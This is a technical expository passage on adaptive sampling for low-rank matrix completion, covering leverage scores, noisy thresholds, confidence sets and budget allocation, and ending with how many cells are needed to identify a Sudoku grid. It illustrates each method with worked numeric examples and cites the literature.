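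The four-by-four table with three rows of (100, 100, 100, 0) and a last row of (0, 0, 0, 1) shows the effect of this. Its two patterns have strengths of 300 and 1, so κ² is 90,000. If the checker had seen the whole table, the formula would give the last row a score of about 4, twice its true value of 2. It would give each large row a score of about 120,000, when the true value is 0.67, so the method would check almost every entry. In the table of fives, κ is about 700.

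The guarantee is therefore useful for tables whose patterns have similar strength, whose coherence is moderate, and whose leverage scores fall off gradually. For such tables, Eftekhari and colleagues prove that sampling in two rounds can take substantially fewer checks than uniform sampling. When κ² is no larger than the coherence, the two-round method needs at most a constant factor more checks than uniform sampling. The researchers think the guarantee's strong dependence on κ comes from the proof and not from the method, since performance in their simulations fell only mildly as κ rose.

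### Reading whole rows to get exact scores

If the column space is incoherent, a checker can avoid relying on rough estimates of the column leverage scores. In a variant by Chen and colleagues, the checker picks a few rows at random and reads them in full. If these rows span the row space of the full table, the column leverage scores calculated from them are exact.

In the four-by-six table, rows 1 and 3 are (1, 2, 3, 1, 4, 5) and (1, 2, 3, 0, 4, 5). Their difference is zero everywhere except in column 4, so column 4 has a leverage score of 3, the maximum. The other columns' scores range from 0.05 to 1.36. Calculating these scores takes twelve checks. Reading rows 1 and 2 instead would give column 4 a score of about 0.1, because row 2 is twice row 1.

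In the full procedure for an n-by-n table, the checker reads each row with a probability of

c × μ0 × r × log n / n

where c is a constant and μ0 is a limit on the coherence of the column space. Incoherence ensures that a random set of this size very probably includes all of the row patterns. The checker then samples further entries by leverage score, using μ0 in place of the unknown row scores, and fills in the table by nuclear norm minimisation. Chen and colleagues prove that this recovers the table with a probability of at least 1 − 10 × n^−10, from a number of checks of the order of μ0 × r × n × log² n. The checker needs no prior knowledge of which columns matter but still has to have an idea of r and μ0.

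This is close to what Krishnamurthy and Singh's checker does, since checking the same positions in every column amounts to reading those rows. Panish and Villani implement the column-by-column algorithm by reading a random share of the rows in full. They report that in many cases the number of full columns the checker then has to read exactly equals the table's rank.

### Using the rank to decide when to stop

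A checker who visits each column only once can't recover from a missed pattern. Ramazanli and Poczos let the checker return to columns that seemed to contain nothing new. Their simplest algorithm requires only the matrix's exact rank in advance.

The checker makes repeated passes over the columns, checking one new random entry in each column per pass. It also builds up a set of chosen rows and an equal number of chosen columns, which meet in a square block of entries. If adding the new entry's row and column would give a larger block in which no column is a linear combination of the others, the checker reads both in full and adds them to the chosen ones. The search ends when the number of chosen columns equals the matrix's rank.

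In the four-by-six table, suppose the checker has already read row 1 and column 1. Checking the entry in row 3, column 4 gives a two-by-two block with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0). Its columns are independent, so the checker reads the rest of row 3 and column 4, and the search ends. Checking row 2, column 4 instead would have given a block with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), which reveals no new pattern. The checker would then keep searching, because it knows the rank is two and has found only one pattern. Luck affects the number of checks, but a finished search always gives the right table because the chosen rows and columns determine every other entry.

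For the table of fives, a checker who knows that the rank is two needs about 20 passes on average to hit one of the 50 deviations, which takes about 20,000 checks. Reading the chosen rows and columns adds about 4,000. The total of 24,000 is less than the 31,000 for leverage sampling with known scores and the 92,000 for the column-by-column algorithm with 90 positions. The search has a 1 per cent chance of taking more than about 88 passes.

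Ramazanli and Poczos describe the difficulty of a table with two numbers instead of coherence. Let k be the smallest number of nonzero entries in any nonzero vector in the column space, and let q be the same for the row space. In the table of fives, k is 50, the number of deviations, and q is 1, because one row pattern sits entirely in the unusual column. With a probability of at least 1 − ε, the algorithm needs at most

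(d + n − r) × r + the smaller of A and B

checks, where

A = (2 × d × n / k) × log(r / ε)

B = (2 × d × n / (k × q)) × (r + 2 + log(1 / ε))

The first part is the number of degrees of freedom, and the rest is the extra checking needed for the search. The product k × q matters because a new pattern appears in at least q columns, and at least k of the d entries in each of those columns reveal it.

For the table of fives, the bound with ε at 0.01 is about 216,000 checks. This is more than the method needs but, unlike the bound for the column-by-column algorithm, it is well below the table's million entries. The bound is far tighter for a typical 1000-by-1000 table of rank 10, in which no combination of the column patterns or of the row patterns has more than nine zeros. In that case k and q are both 991, and the search needs at most 34 checks beyond the 19,900 degrees of freedom.

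The formula also shows that one incoherent space can make up for a coherent one. If a single row is unusual, k is 1 and the column-by-column algorithm has to check nearly every entry. But if that row's pattern spreads over all the columns, q is large and B stays small. The search covers nearly the whole table only when k and q are both close to 1, as in a table with a single nonzero entry.

### The cost of not knowing the rank

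A checker who doesn't know the rank can't tell whether the search is over. Ramazanli and Poczos suggest stopping after T passes in a row without finding anything new. This adds T × n checks and a probability of stopping too early of at most

exp(−T × k × q / d)

In the table of fives, reducing this probability to 1 per cent takes 92 passes, or 92,000 checks. Finding the unusual column takes only about 20,000, so most of the checks go towards making sure that there isn't another one. The checker has to choose T without knowing k and q. If k × q is at least d, so that a pass hits a new pattern at least once on average, about five passes are enough for the same confidence.

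Guaranteeing that no pattern is missed takes even more checks. Ramazanli and Poczos prove that the column-by-column test can never miss a pattern if it checks more positions in each column than the largest number of zeros in any nonzero vector in the column space, because a missed pattern would leave a nonzero remainder with zeros at every checked position. In the four-by-six table, the largest number of zeros is two, as in the vector (0, 0, 1, −2), so any three rows are enough. The checker then reads two columns in full and three entries in each of the other four, for a total of 20 checks instead of the 16 that worked with a lucky choice of rows.

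For a typical table of rank r, the largest number of zeros is r − 1, so r positions are enough and the total equals the degrees of freedom. For the table of fives, the largest number of zeros is 950, so the checker must check 951 positions in every column, or 95 per cent of the table, to be certain. By checking only 90 positions per column, the checker accepted a small risk and checked about 9 per cent of the table.

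The deterministic version is of limited use because a checker can't know the largest number of zeros before seeing the column space. Any upper limit on that number is enough, though, and prior knowledge may supply one. A checker who has estimates of the rank, k and q can also avoid returning to earlier columns. *Lifelong Matrix Completion with Sparsity-Number* (Ramazanli, 2022) proves the same bound on the number of checks for an algorithm that finds the column space in a single pass and then reads the few rows it needs.

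Some entries may also cost more to check than others. Ramazanli and Poczos consider methods that read some rows in full, use them to find the independent columns, and then read those columns. If all the entries in a column cost the same but costs differ between columns, testing the lowest-cost columns first gives the lowest total cost among such methods. If every entry has its own cost, choosing the lowest-cost rows and then the lowest-cost columns can miss the best plan. In one of their four-by-four examples, this costs 32 when another choice costs 31. They prove that this approach never costs more than twice as much as the best plan.

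### Reaching the minimum without reading whole columns

Every method described so far, except the basic two-round one, reads some rows or columns in full. Pimentel-Alarcón and Nowak, in *Adaptive Strategy for Restricted-Sampling Noisy Low-Rank Matrix Completion*, study cases where this is impossible, such as a recommender in which no customer can rate every item and children can't rate wines. Their algorithm recovers almost every table from the minimum number of checks, (d + n − r) × r, and can do so with at most r + 1 checks in any column if the table has enough columns.

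The algorithm finds the column space from small groups of rows. In a table of rank r, the values in any r + 1 rows satisfy the same linear relation in every column. To find the relation for one group, the checker needs the entries in those rows from r independent columns. The relations from d − r suitably overlapping groups determine the whole column space. The checker can then fill in each remaining column by checking r of its entries.

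For example, a four-by-six table of rank one might have columns that are all multiples of (1, 2, 1, 3). Two checks in column 1 show that row 2 is twice row 1, two in column 2 show that row 3 equals row 1, and two in column 3 show that row 4 is three times row 1. One check in each of the other three columns completes the table. This takes nine checks, which equals (4 + 6 − 1) × 1, with at most two in any column.

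"Almost every" here means that a table with randomly drawn patterns meets the conditions with probability 1. But the exceptions include the kind of table that makes adaptive checking valuable. If column 4 is (1, 2, 0, 5), the rank is two, so the checker needs two independent columns for each group of three rows, but most pairs of columns are multiples of each other and give no unique relation. A table of fives with one unusual column fails for the same reason.

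The adaptive part of the algorithm is a search for groups of rows that the checker can get answers for, and it doesn't depend on the values. The search matters when a customer may be unable to rate some items. A checker who can look at any entry could write down the whole plan before the first check. This fits Ramazanli and Poczos's result that the search requires almost no extra checks in a typical table, where no row or column is special.

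Careful placement still saves checks over random placement. For a 100-by-100 table of rank 10, the minimum is 1,900 checks, an average of 19 per column. Pimentel-Alarcón and Nowak tested three standard completion methods on such tables with random checks, and in the best of 100 trials these needed about 30 per column. All three methods failed when given the entries that the new algorithm had chosen. The minimum number of checks is therefore enough only if the method used to fill in the table suits the way the checker chose the entries.

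A checker may also have a complete, related table that can reveal the important rows and columns before the first check. *Optimal Transfer Learning for Missing Not-at-Random Matrix Completion* (2025) analyses this case with noisy answers. The checker uses the related table to choose the most informative rows and columns, and the guaranteed error then doesn't depend on coherence, whereas the guarantee for passive sampling gets worse as coherence rises. This advantage comes from prior knowledge, so it depends on how closely the important rows and columns of the two tables match.

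## How is the next entry chosen when answers are noisy?

The column-by-column test needs exact answers, because it fills in a column only if the patterns found so far match its checked entries exactly. Suppose answers can be off by about 0.1 and the checker again looks at rows 1 and 3 of the four-by-six table, in which every column except column 4 is a multiple of (1, 2, 1, 3).

The checker correctly reads column 1 as (1, 2, 1, 3). In column 2, the answers for rows 1 and 3 are 2.01 and 1.99 instead of 2 and 2. No multiple of (1, 1) matches them, so the checker reads the whole column, gets (2.01, 4.1, 1.99, 5.9) and lists it as a second pattern. From then on, some combination of the two patterns matches any two answers. In column 3, the answers are 3.1 and 2.9, and the only combination that matches is −17 times the first pattern plus 10 times the second. This gives 7 and 8 for rows 2 and 4,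 where the true values are 6 and 9, so errors of 0.1 in the answers become errors of 1. Column 4 contains a new pattern, but some combination also matches its answers of 1 and 0 exactly, so the checker fills in 6 and −3.5 where the true values are 2 and 5.

Noise makes the test too strict at first and far too lenient later. Checking more positions per column only delays the switch. With 90 positions, the checker may read 90 columns in full, after which every column passes the test.

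### Replacing the exact match with a threshold

The usual remedy is to accept a column if its mismatch is small. The mismatch is the square root of the summed squared differences between the answers and the closest combination of listed patterns. In the example it is 0.01 for column 2, 0.14 for column 3 and 0.71 for column 4. With a threshold of 0.2, the checker fills in columns 2 and 3 correctly and reads only column 4 in full. A threshold of 0.1 would waste checks on column 3, and a threshold of 0.8 would miss the new pattern in column 4.

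Balcan and Zhang, in *Noise-Tolerant Life-Long Matrix Completion via Adaptive Sampling*, work out how high the threshold should be. They scale every column to length 1, where length is the square root of the sum of squares, and assume that the errors in each column have a length of at most ε. Otherwise the errors can take any form, including one designed to mislead. For a table with d rows, m checked positions per column and k patterns on the list, the threshold is

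C × √(m × k × ε / d)

where C is a constant. The square root comes from the way errors spread. If a newly listed column is nearly parallel to the patterns already on the list, a small error in it can tilt the estimated column space a long way, as column 2 did in the example. The tilt is roughly the error divided by the angle between the new column and the old patterns. Listing only columns whose angle is at least of the order of √ε keeps the tilt at about ε / √ε, which is √ε.

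If the column space is incoherent and m is large enough, the filled-in columns are then off by at most

9 × (d / m) × √(k × ε)

with high probability. The required m grows with μ0 × r + d × k × ε, where r is the rank and μ0 the coherence of the column space. Noise therefore adds little to the number of checks only when ε is below about μ0 × r / (d × k). In a table with 1000 rows and the lowest possible coherence, that is about 0.001 once the checker has found all the patterns.

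The bound on the error is weak at that noise level. With 100 checks per column and ten patterns, the bound is 9, but filling in zeros would give an error of only 1. The bound falls below 1 only when ε is less than about 1/81,000. The theorem is more useful for showing how errors grow than for predicting their size in a table of this kind.

*Adaptive Noisy Matrix Completion* (Ramazanli, 2022) reduces the number of checks by keeping a running estimate of the tilt. The checker looks at more positions when the estimated column space may be far off and fewer when it is probably accurate. If the patterns point in very different directions, the tilt can be as small as k × ε instead of √(k × ε). For 1000 rows, ten patterns and ε of 0.001, the number of checks required because of noise then falls by a factor of about 100, ignoring constants.

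### When whole columns are wrong

Sometimes most answers are exact but a few columns are useless, for example because one machine in a network reports random numbers. Balcan and Zhang show that a checker can still recover the whole table exactly and identify the bad columns. The checker keeps the exact test, so every random column fails it and goes on the list. Good columns are combinations of good patterns, so the checker never needs a random column to fill them in. At the end, it deletes every listed column that it never used to fill in another.

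Balcan and Zhang's guarantee allows at most m − r − 1 bad columns, or 87 for a table of rank two with 90 positions. It also requires each real pattern to appear in at least two good columns. The table of fives breaks this condition because only one column contains the 50 deviations. The checker would read that column in full, never use it to fill in another column, and delete it as an error. They argue that the condition is necessary, since a real pattern that occurs once looks the same as a column of errors.

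### Spending more checks on larger columns

The two-pass method that Krishnamurthy and Singh propose for tables of only roughly low rank also works when answers are noisy. For a table with d rows and n columns, the steps are:

1. Check m1 random entries in each column. Estimate the column's squared size as d / m1 times the sum of the squared answers.
2. Spread a further m2 × n checks over the columns in proportion to their estimated squared sizes. A column with three times the length of another gets nine times as many checks.
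3. Put zeros in the unchecked cells and scale up the answers from the second pass to compensate. The rank-r table closest to the result is the estimate.

Let a be 6 × √(r × μ / m2) × log((d + n) / δ). With a probability of at least 1 − 2δ, the error satisfies

error ≤ error of the best rank-r table + size of the table × (a + √a)

μ measures how unevenly the values are spread within a column, and is 1 when they all have the same magnitude. The bound requires m1 to be at least 32 × μ × log(n / δ) but places no condition on how size varies between columns. If all of a table's size is in one column, an earlier guarantee for squared error under uniform sampling gets worse by a factor of n, while this bound stays the same.

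The constants are again large. For a 1000-by-1000 table with r of 10, μ of 1 and δ of 0.1, the first pass alone takes 295 checks per column, and the added error falls below the size of the table only when m2 exceeds about 240,000. For small errors, halving the added error takes about 16 times as many checks, or four times as many if the table has rank exactly r.

Krishnamurthy and Singh also treat the case of a low-rank table plus random noise. Part of the remaining error then shrinks as m2 grows, but another part, of the order of

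noise level × √(r × μ / d)

does not. In their model the noise belongs to the table, so checking an entry again returns the same wrong value. With 1000 rows, rank 10 and μ of 1, about a tenth of the noise remains, ignoring constants and logarithms. The rest cancels out because each pattern draws on many entries.

The method has little chance of finding the unusual column in the table of fives. That column's squared size is 25,050 and every other column's is 25,000, so it gets only 0.2 per cent more checks than each of the others.

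### Scores for a single entry

Other methods give every unchecked entry a score, check the entry with the highest score, update their predictions and repeat. Rish and Tesauro proposed an early method for choosing which ratings to collect. The common scores measure different things, so an entry can rank first on one and low on another.

*Predicted variance* is the average squared distance between the prediction and the true value. Suppose twelve customers rate films out of 20. Earlier films show that customers 1 to 9 always agree with each other, while customers 10, 11 and 12 each have their own tastes. For a new film, the predicted variance is 4 for each of the first nine customers and 9 for each of the others, for a total of 63. Each answer has an error with variance 1. A checker who always picks the most uncertain entry asks customers 10, 11 and 12. Each answer lowers that customer's variance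 from 9 to 0.9, so the total after three checks is 38.7.

*Expected reduction of total error* counts what a check reveals about all the entries. If the predictions follow bell curves, the reduction from checking entry i is the sum, over every entry j, of

(covariance of i and j)² / (variance of i + variance of the answer's error)

where covariance measures how far two values move together. Any two of the first nine customers have a covariance of 4. Asking one of them lowers the total by 9 × 16/5, or 28.8, while asking customer 10 lowers it by 81/10, or 8.1. A checker who uses this score asks customer 1 first and then two of the others, which brings the total down to 18.0. After a fourth check, both checkers have asked someone from the group and all three of the others, so they end up level at 9.9. The choice of score matters here only when the budget is smaller than the number of patterns.

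In this example, the scores don't depend on the answers, so the checker could have chosen all the entries in advance, as in the fixed designs covered later. Answers affect the choice when they change the checker's view of the patterns themselves.

*Entropy* measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible answers. For bell curves it ranks entries in the same order as variance, but for star ratings the two rankings can differ. If a customer is equally likely to give a film one star or five, the variance is 4 and the entropy is 1 bit. If all five ratings are equally likely, the variance is 2 and the entropy is 2.3 bits.

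Choosing entries by *disagreement among fitted models* avoids wasting checks on pure noise. The checker fits several models that each fill in the whole table, for example from different subsets of the answers, and checks the entry on which their predictions differ most. If a customer rates films at random, the predicted variance of their next answer is high, but the models disagree little because they all predict the same average rating.

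All four scores depend on their models, so they have the same weakness as leverage scores estimated from a sample. A checker who has seen only fives cannot tell that there is an unusual column. The checker still needs some random checks to find patterns that the models do not contain.

The best score also depends on the goal. In *Active Learning and Search on Low-Rank Matrices*, Sutherland, Poczos and Schneider (2013) choose checks to understand the underlying model, to predict the unchecked entries, or to find as many "positive" entries as possible. A researcher looking for drugs that act on a certain protein may have the third goal, and would then check promising entries even when the answers reveal little about the other entries.

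### Checks with different costs

If some checks cost more than others, a natural rule is to divide each entry's score by its cost. Panish and Villani tried this on noisy 100-by-100 tables of rank 5, starting with 20 per cent of the entries. They scored each entry by averaging the unchecked shares of its row and its column. In one test, most entries cost about 0.5, but every entry in a tenth of the rows cost 10.

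The score is at most 1, so an expensive entry's ratio can never exceed 1/10. A cheap entry's ratio stays above that until about 95 per cent of its row and column have been covered. The rule therefore leaves the expensive rows until nearly everything else is done, even if one of them has a pattern of its own. Panish and Villani present the rule as a toy model, and the score does not depend on the answers.

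In some problems, the checker learns how long a check takes only by making it. *Low Rank Learning for Offline Query Optimization* (2025) uses a table of the times a database takes to answer each query under different settings. Checking an entry means running the query, so slow entries take longer to check. The checker wants a fast setting for each query and doesn't need accurate times for all the slow ones. Most earlier methods assume that every check takes the same amount of time, so the paper uses a rule that weighs the possible improvement in speed against the time spent looking for it.

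### Experiments that add checks to a partly filled table

Ruchansky, Crovella and Terzi (2015), in *Matrix Completion with Queries*, start from a table with some entries already checked. Their method, Order&Extend, describes each row and column of a rank-r table by r hidden numbers. Each entry is the sum of the products of its row's numbers and the matching numbers for its column. If the checker knows the hidden numbers for r rows and has checked a column's entries in those rows, r equations give the column's hidden numbers. The checker works through the rows and columns in an order designed to leave as few equations missing as possible, and checks another entry whenever an equation is missing.

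The method also adds checks when the equations are *unstable*, meaning that small errors in the answers cause large errors in the solution. It measures instability by how many times larger a small relative error can grow, which is about 34 for column 3 in the example at the start of this section. For each possible extra entry, the checker guesses an answer from the values already seen in its row and column. It then checks only the entry that would make the equations most stable. If none helps enough, the checker leaves the column until later.

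Ruchansky and colleagues tested Order&Extend on nine datasets, including film and joke ratings, internet traffic and network delays. They usually began with random checks amounting to 30 to 50 per cent of the degrees of freedom. They gave two standard completion methods the same number of extra checks, at random positions. Order&Extend needed far fewer checks for the same error, and its total was generally close to the number of degrees of freedom. For the Netflix table at rank 40, they calculate that the usual guarantee for random checks requires more than 151 million entries, although the table has only about 20 million degrees of freedom.

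The experiments change both where the checks go and how the table is filled in, so they don't show how much each change helps. This matters because Pimentel-Alarcón and Nowak found that standard methods for filling in the table can fail on carefully chosen entries.

Ruchansky and colleagues criticise earlier experiments with uncertainty scores. A method by Chakraborty and colleagues started with 50 to 60 per cent of the entries known and did not improve much on random checks. The main experiments by Sutherland and colleagues had low errors but used 10-by-10 tables, so they give no evidence about larger ones. The case for choosing checks carefully may be strongest when there is almost no data. In *Cold-start Active Learning with Robust Ordinal Matrix Factorization* (2014), Houlsby, Hernandez-Lobato and Ghahramani report useful gains starting with the first chosen rating.

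Extra checks can also average out noise if the checker spreads them over more columns. In the algorithm of Pimentel-Alarcón and Nowak, the checker can use more than r columns for each group of rows, where r is the rank, and the estimate approaches the best possible one as the number of columns grows. For 100 rows and rank 10, using 20 columns per group instead of 10 means learning from 1,800 columns instead of 900, still with 11 checks in each.

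### Can the checker tell how wrong the table is?

Order&Extend leaves entries blank when it runs out of checks, so the checker can see where information is missing. Most methods fill in every cell, even without enough information. To know how far to trust the result, a checker needs a *confidence set*, a collection of tables around the estimate that contains the true one with a stated probability, such as 95 per cent.

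Carpentier, Klopp and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive confidence sets for matrix completion*, study when a confidence set can be both *honest* and *adaptive*. An honest set contains the true table with at least the stated probability, whichever of the tables the checker considers possible is the true one. An adaptive set is small when the true rank is low, even though the checker doesn't know the rank. They find that when the noise level is unknown, sets with both properties exist if the checker can check the same entry twice with independent errors, but not if each entry can be checked only once.

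Suppose the true value of an entry is 4, the checker's estimate is 3, and each answer is equally likely to be 3.5 or 4.5. The squared gap between an answer and the estimate is then 0.25 or 2.25, which averages 1.25. The error in the estimate contributes 1 and noise contributes 0.25. But the average would also be 1.25 if the estimate were right and the noise had a variance of 1.25. A checker who knows the noise variance can subtract it from the average. Otherwise, one answer per entry isn't enough to distinguish error in the estimates from noise in the answers.

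With two answers, the checker multiplies their gaps instead of squaring one:

(first answer − estimate) × (second answer − estimate)

The four equally likely results are 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 2.25, and their average is 1. The errors in the answers cancel on average because they are independent, so only the squared error of the estimate remains. The checker averages this product over many random entries, using answers that were not used to make the estimate.

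The impossibility proof for single checks compares two tables. The first is all zeros, and each answer is +1 or −1 at random. In the second, each entry is 0.2 or −0.2, and each answer is still +1 or −1 but has a 60 per cent chance of matching the entry's sign. If the signs are unknown, any single answer looks like a fair coin toss for both tables. Two answers about the same entry would agree 52 per cent of the time for the second table and 50 per cent for the first. With single checks, only the low-rank pattern across many entries could reveal the difference, and Carpentier and colleagues prove that no test can detect it if the values are too small relative to the number of checks.

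Honest sets still exist in that case, but they have to be wider than a good estimate's error justifies. If the checker allows for ranks up to k and the true rank is 1, the squared width must be about √k times the squared error of a good estimate, ignoring constants. For k = 100, that makes the squared width about ten times the squared error, though the theorem requires a table with at least a million rows for a k this large. When the noise level is known, checking each entry once is enough, and *Constructing confidence sets for the matrix completion problem* (Carpentier, Klopp and Löffler, 2017) gives a practical procedure.

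Random sampling rarely checks the same entry twice. If a checker makes 100,000 random checks in a 1000-by-1000 table of star ratings and sets half aside for estimating the error, that half contains only about 1,200 pairs of checks on the same entry. At 95 per cent confidence, the formula of Carpentier and colleagues then adds a margin of about 4 to the average squared error, equivalent to an error of two stars. If the checker instead used those 50,000 checks to check 25,000 random entries twice, the margin would fall to about 0.9. Carpentier and colleagues similarly suggest encouraging users of services like Netflix to rate films more than once.

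Even a good confidence set describes only the average error. If a checker fills in the table of fives with only fives, the average squared error is 0.00005, and a sample of 1,200 random pairs has about a 6 per cent chance of including a deviation. The checker would rightly conclude that the table is accurate on average but would probably miss the unusual column.

Double checks also fail if both answers share a mistake. If every answer is one star too high, the estimate will be about one star too high too, so the product of the gaps will average close to zero. A later section covers the same problem, which also arises when a checker relies on an AI system's own confidence.

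### Dividing a budget among several tables

To decide which of several tables should get more checks, a checker needs the average error of each. *Active multiple matrix completion with adaptive confidence sets* (Locatelli, Carpentier and Valko, 2019) gives the example of a company that surveys customers in several regions, with a separate table for each region. Some tables have a higher rank than others and need more checks, but the company doesn't know which.

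The MALocate algorithm chooses a table, and each check returns a noisy answer about a random entry in it. MALocate estimates the table from half of the answers and uses the entries that appear twice in the other half to calculate an upper limit on the estimate's error. To keep the worst table's total error low, it next checks the table with the highest limit. To keep the sum of errors low, it instead divides each limit by the number of checks the table has already had, a rough measure of how much another check would help, and chooses the table with the highest result. Each time it returns to a table, it doubles the number of checks made there.

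Locatelli and colleagues tested MALocate on ten 200-by-200 tables, nine of rank 10 and one of rank 40. Their formulas imply that, to minimise the largest squared error on any table, the rank-40 table should get 31 per cent of the budget, compared with 10 per cent under an even split. This reduces the bound on that error to about a third of its even-split value. To minimise the sum of errors, the best share is 18 per cent, which lowers the bound by only about 7 per cent. In simulations averaged over 15 runs, each version of MALocate did well on the goal it was designed for, and an even split matched it only when there were many checks. On the largest error, MALocate did only slightly worse than a checker who could see the true errors.

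Repeated answers are available in some settings. Music listeners may play the same song several times, and tasting studies sometimes give people the same sample again a week later. Locatelli and colleagues say that their approach cannot extend to data without repeats. They prove that, when repeats are available, no strategy can guarantee a worst-table error lower than MALocate's by more than constant and logarithmic factors, even if it knows every table's rank in advance.

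## How many cells must be revealed to identify a hidden puzzle grid?

A puzzle has finitely many valid grids, whereas the entries of a low-rank table can take infinitely many values. In principle, a checker can therefore list every valid grid and cross out those that contradict each new answer. When only one grid is left, it must be the hidden one, so the number of checks needed can be found by counting the grids that remain after each answer.

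The number of cells that must be revealed depends on who chooses them. A *setter* knows the finished grid and picks clues that leave it as the only solution, as in a newspaper puzzle. A *prober* doesn't know the grid and reveals one cell at a time, like the adaptive checkers in the previous sections.

Hatami and Qian (2016), in *Teaching dimension, VC dimension and critical sets for Latin squares*, call a set of clues that fits only one grid a *teaching set*, a term from learning theory. A teacher who knows the grid could identify it to a student by revealing only those clues. Some grids have smaller teaching sets than others. The minimum for nine-by-nine Sudoku is 17 clues, but McGuire and colleagues stress that very few grids have a 17-clue puzzle.

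A prober's plan is a *decision tree*. It names a first cell to check, then a next cell for each possible answer, until only one grid is left. The *query complexity* is the number of checks the best plan needs in the worst case. The cells revealed by the end form a teaching set for the hidden grid, so the prober can never use fewer checks on a grid than the setter's smallest set of clues. Goschin (2012), in *From Exact Learning to Computing Boolean Functions and Back Again*, describes learning from a teacher as the prober's best case, in which every guess about what to ask next is right.

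A learner searching for an answer can need many more checks than a teacher who already knows it. Suppose a hidden number lies between 0 and 1, and each check shows whether a chosen point is above or below it. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) gives about 10 as the number of checks needed to find the number to within 0.001, since each check can halve the remaining interval. A teacher who knows the number needs only two points, one just below it and one just above, however small the permitted error.

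### What the setter's clues have to hit

In this four-by-four Sudoku, each row, column and two-by-two box contains the digits 1 to 4. The letters mark four groups of cells.

| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 (A) | 2 (A) | 3 (B) | 4 (B) |
| Row 2 | 3 (C) | 4 (C) | 1 (D) | 2 (D) |
| Row 3 | 2 (A) | 1 (A) | 4 (B) | 3 (B) |
| Row 4 | 4 (C) | 3 (C) | 2 (D) | 1 (D) |

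If the 1s and 2s in group A trade places, every row, column and box still contains all four digits. A puzzle with no clue in group A therefore has at least two solutions, even if the other 12 cells are all clues. McGuire and colleagues call such a group an *unavoidable set*. Groups B, C and D are unavoidable sets for the same reason. Since the four groups don't overlap, this grid needs at least four clues.

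One clue from each group is not always enough, because the grid has other unavoidable sets. For example, the cells in rows 1 and 2 of columns 1 and 3 include one from each group but contain only 1s and 3s, so swapping every 2 in the grid with every 4 gives another valid grid with the same clues.

A better choice is 1 in row 1, column 1; 2 in row 2, column 4; 4 in row 3, column 3; and 3 in row 4, column 2. Row 2 already has a 2, so the 2 in the top-left box must go in row 1, column 2. Column 2 already has a 3, so the box's 3 goes in row 2, column 1, and its 4 goes in the last cell. Similar steps fill in the rest of the grid, so four clues are enough.

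A puzzle has only one solution exactly when its clues include at least one cell from every unavoidable set. Tjusila, Besançon and colleagues (2023) prove this in a few lines in *How Many Clues To Give?*. If the clues miss an unavoidable set, rearranging that set gives a second solution. Conversely, if there is a second solution, the cells where it differs from the setter's grid form an unavoidable set without a clue. In nine-by-nine Sudoku, 77 badly placed clues can leave two solutions, but any 78 leave only one.

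McGuire and colleagues used unavoidable sets to search for 16-clue puzzles. A nine-by-nine grid has about 3.4 × 10^16 subsets of 16 cells, too many to test one by one. For each grid, their program found unavoidable sets of up to 12 cells, listed the groups of 16 cells that include at least one cell from every set, and ran only those groups through a solver. They treated grids as equivalent if relabelling digits, swapping suitable rows or columns, or reflecting the grid turns one into another. That left 5,472,730,538 grids to search, which took about 800 processor-years.

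The setter's problem is also hard for a single grid. Tjusila and colleagues modelled it as a contest between a setter who places clues and an opponent who looks for a second solution. With up to four days of computing per run, they found the smallest clue set for 45 of 50 nine-by-nine grids. They cite a proof that the problem for grids of any size belongs to a class thought to be harder than NP-complete problems. Eppstein and Zhang (2026), in *Sudoku Grids That Require Many Clues*, interpret the same proof more narrowly, as covering the problem of adding the fewest clues to a partly clued grid. They say it is still unknown how hard the problem is for a finished grid with no clues already placed.

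A small clue set also identifies the hidden grid only if the solver is sure that the grid obeys the rules. Only one valid grid matches the four clues in the example, but many invalid grids match them too. To confirm that the hidden grid is valid, the solver would have to look at all 16 cells, because any unseen cell could hold a wrong digit. Goschin proves a general version for objects made of yes-or-no entries. The number of entries needed to identify an object within a class, plus the number needed to prove that it belongs to the class, is at least the total number of entries.

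### Why a prober needs more checks than a setter

After k checks on a grid with N digits, a prober can receive at most N^k different sequences of answers. If there are more valid grids than sequences, at least two grids produce the same answers and the prober can't tell them apart. There are 288 valid four-by-four grids, and four checks give at most 4^4 = 256 sequences, so the prober needs at least five checks in the worst case. There are about 6.67 × 10^21 valid nine-by-nine grids. For these, 22 checks give at most about 9.8 × 10^20 sequences, which is too few, and 23 give at most about 8.9 × 10^21, so the prober needs at least 23 checks in the worst case.

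McGuire and colleagues list the number of grids and the fewest clues for four sizes of Sudoku. The last column shows the result of applying the counting argument to each size.

| Size | Valid grids | Fewest clues, easiest grid | Least checks for a prober, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 288 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 × 6 | 28,200,960 | 8 | 10 |
| 8 × 8 | about 2.9 × 10^16 | 14 | 19 |
| 9 × 9 | about 6.67 × 10^21 | 17 | 23 |

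Part of the gap arises because the setter's column is for the easiest grid and the prober's column is for the hardest. But the prober's task is also hard on average. If all nine-by-nine grids are equally likely, the same kind of count shows that any plan needs an average of at least 22.9 checks. This count doesn't prove that 23 checks are enough.

The setter can need fewer cells than the prober because the setter's choice of positions depends on the grid. If the clues had to go in the same 17 cells of every nine-by-nine grid, they could form at most 9^17 (about 1.7 × 10^16) combinations of digits, enough to identify only about one grid in 400,000. A setter who can choose the cells has about 1.3 × 10^17 ways to place 17 clues and can look for one that identifies the particular grid.

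In the four-by-four example, too, the four clue positions identify that grid, but a prober who revealed the same cells of another grid might find a 1 in each. That would leave 18 possible grids, which differ in how the 2s, 3s and 4s are arranged. No four positions can identify every grid, because four cells can hold at most 256 combinations of values and there are 288 grids.

McGuire and colleagues noticed a pattern linking the number of completed grids to the minimum number of clues. There are 288 four-by-four grids, which is between 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 and 4 × 6 × 8 × 10 = 1,920. The larger product has four factors, and the minimum number of clues is also four. Similar products, starting from the grid's side length and rising in steps of two, give the right minimum for the other three sizes. Nobody has proved that the pattern must hold.

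The prober sometimes needs far more checks than either count suggests. In a four-by-four table of zeros with a single 1, a setter needs only one clue, the 1 itself. There are 16 possible tables and each check has two possible answers, so counting shows that the prober needs at least four checks. In the worst case, the prober needs 15.

*Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) covers such cases with the *extended teaching dimension*. This is the smallest number such that, for every possible pattern of answers, some set of that many checks leaves at most one candidate. The patterns include those that no candidate produces, such as all 0s in the example, which makes the number 15. When answers are yes or no, a prober needs at least this many checks in the worst case, and at least log2 of the number of candidates. The product of these two numbers is always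 enough, up to a constant factor.

### Revealing the cell that splits the remaining grids most evenly

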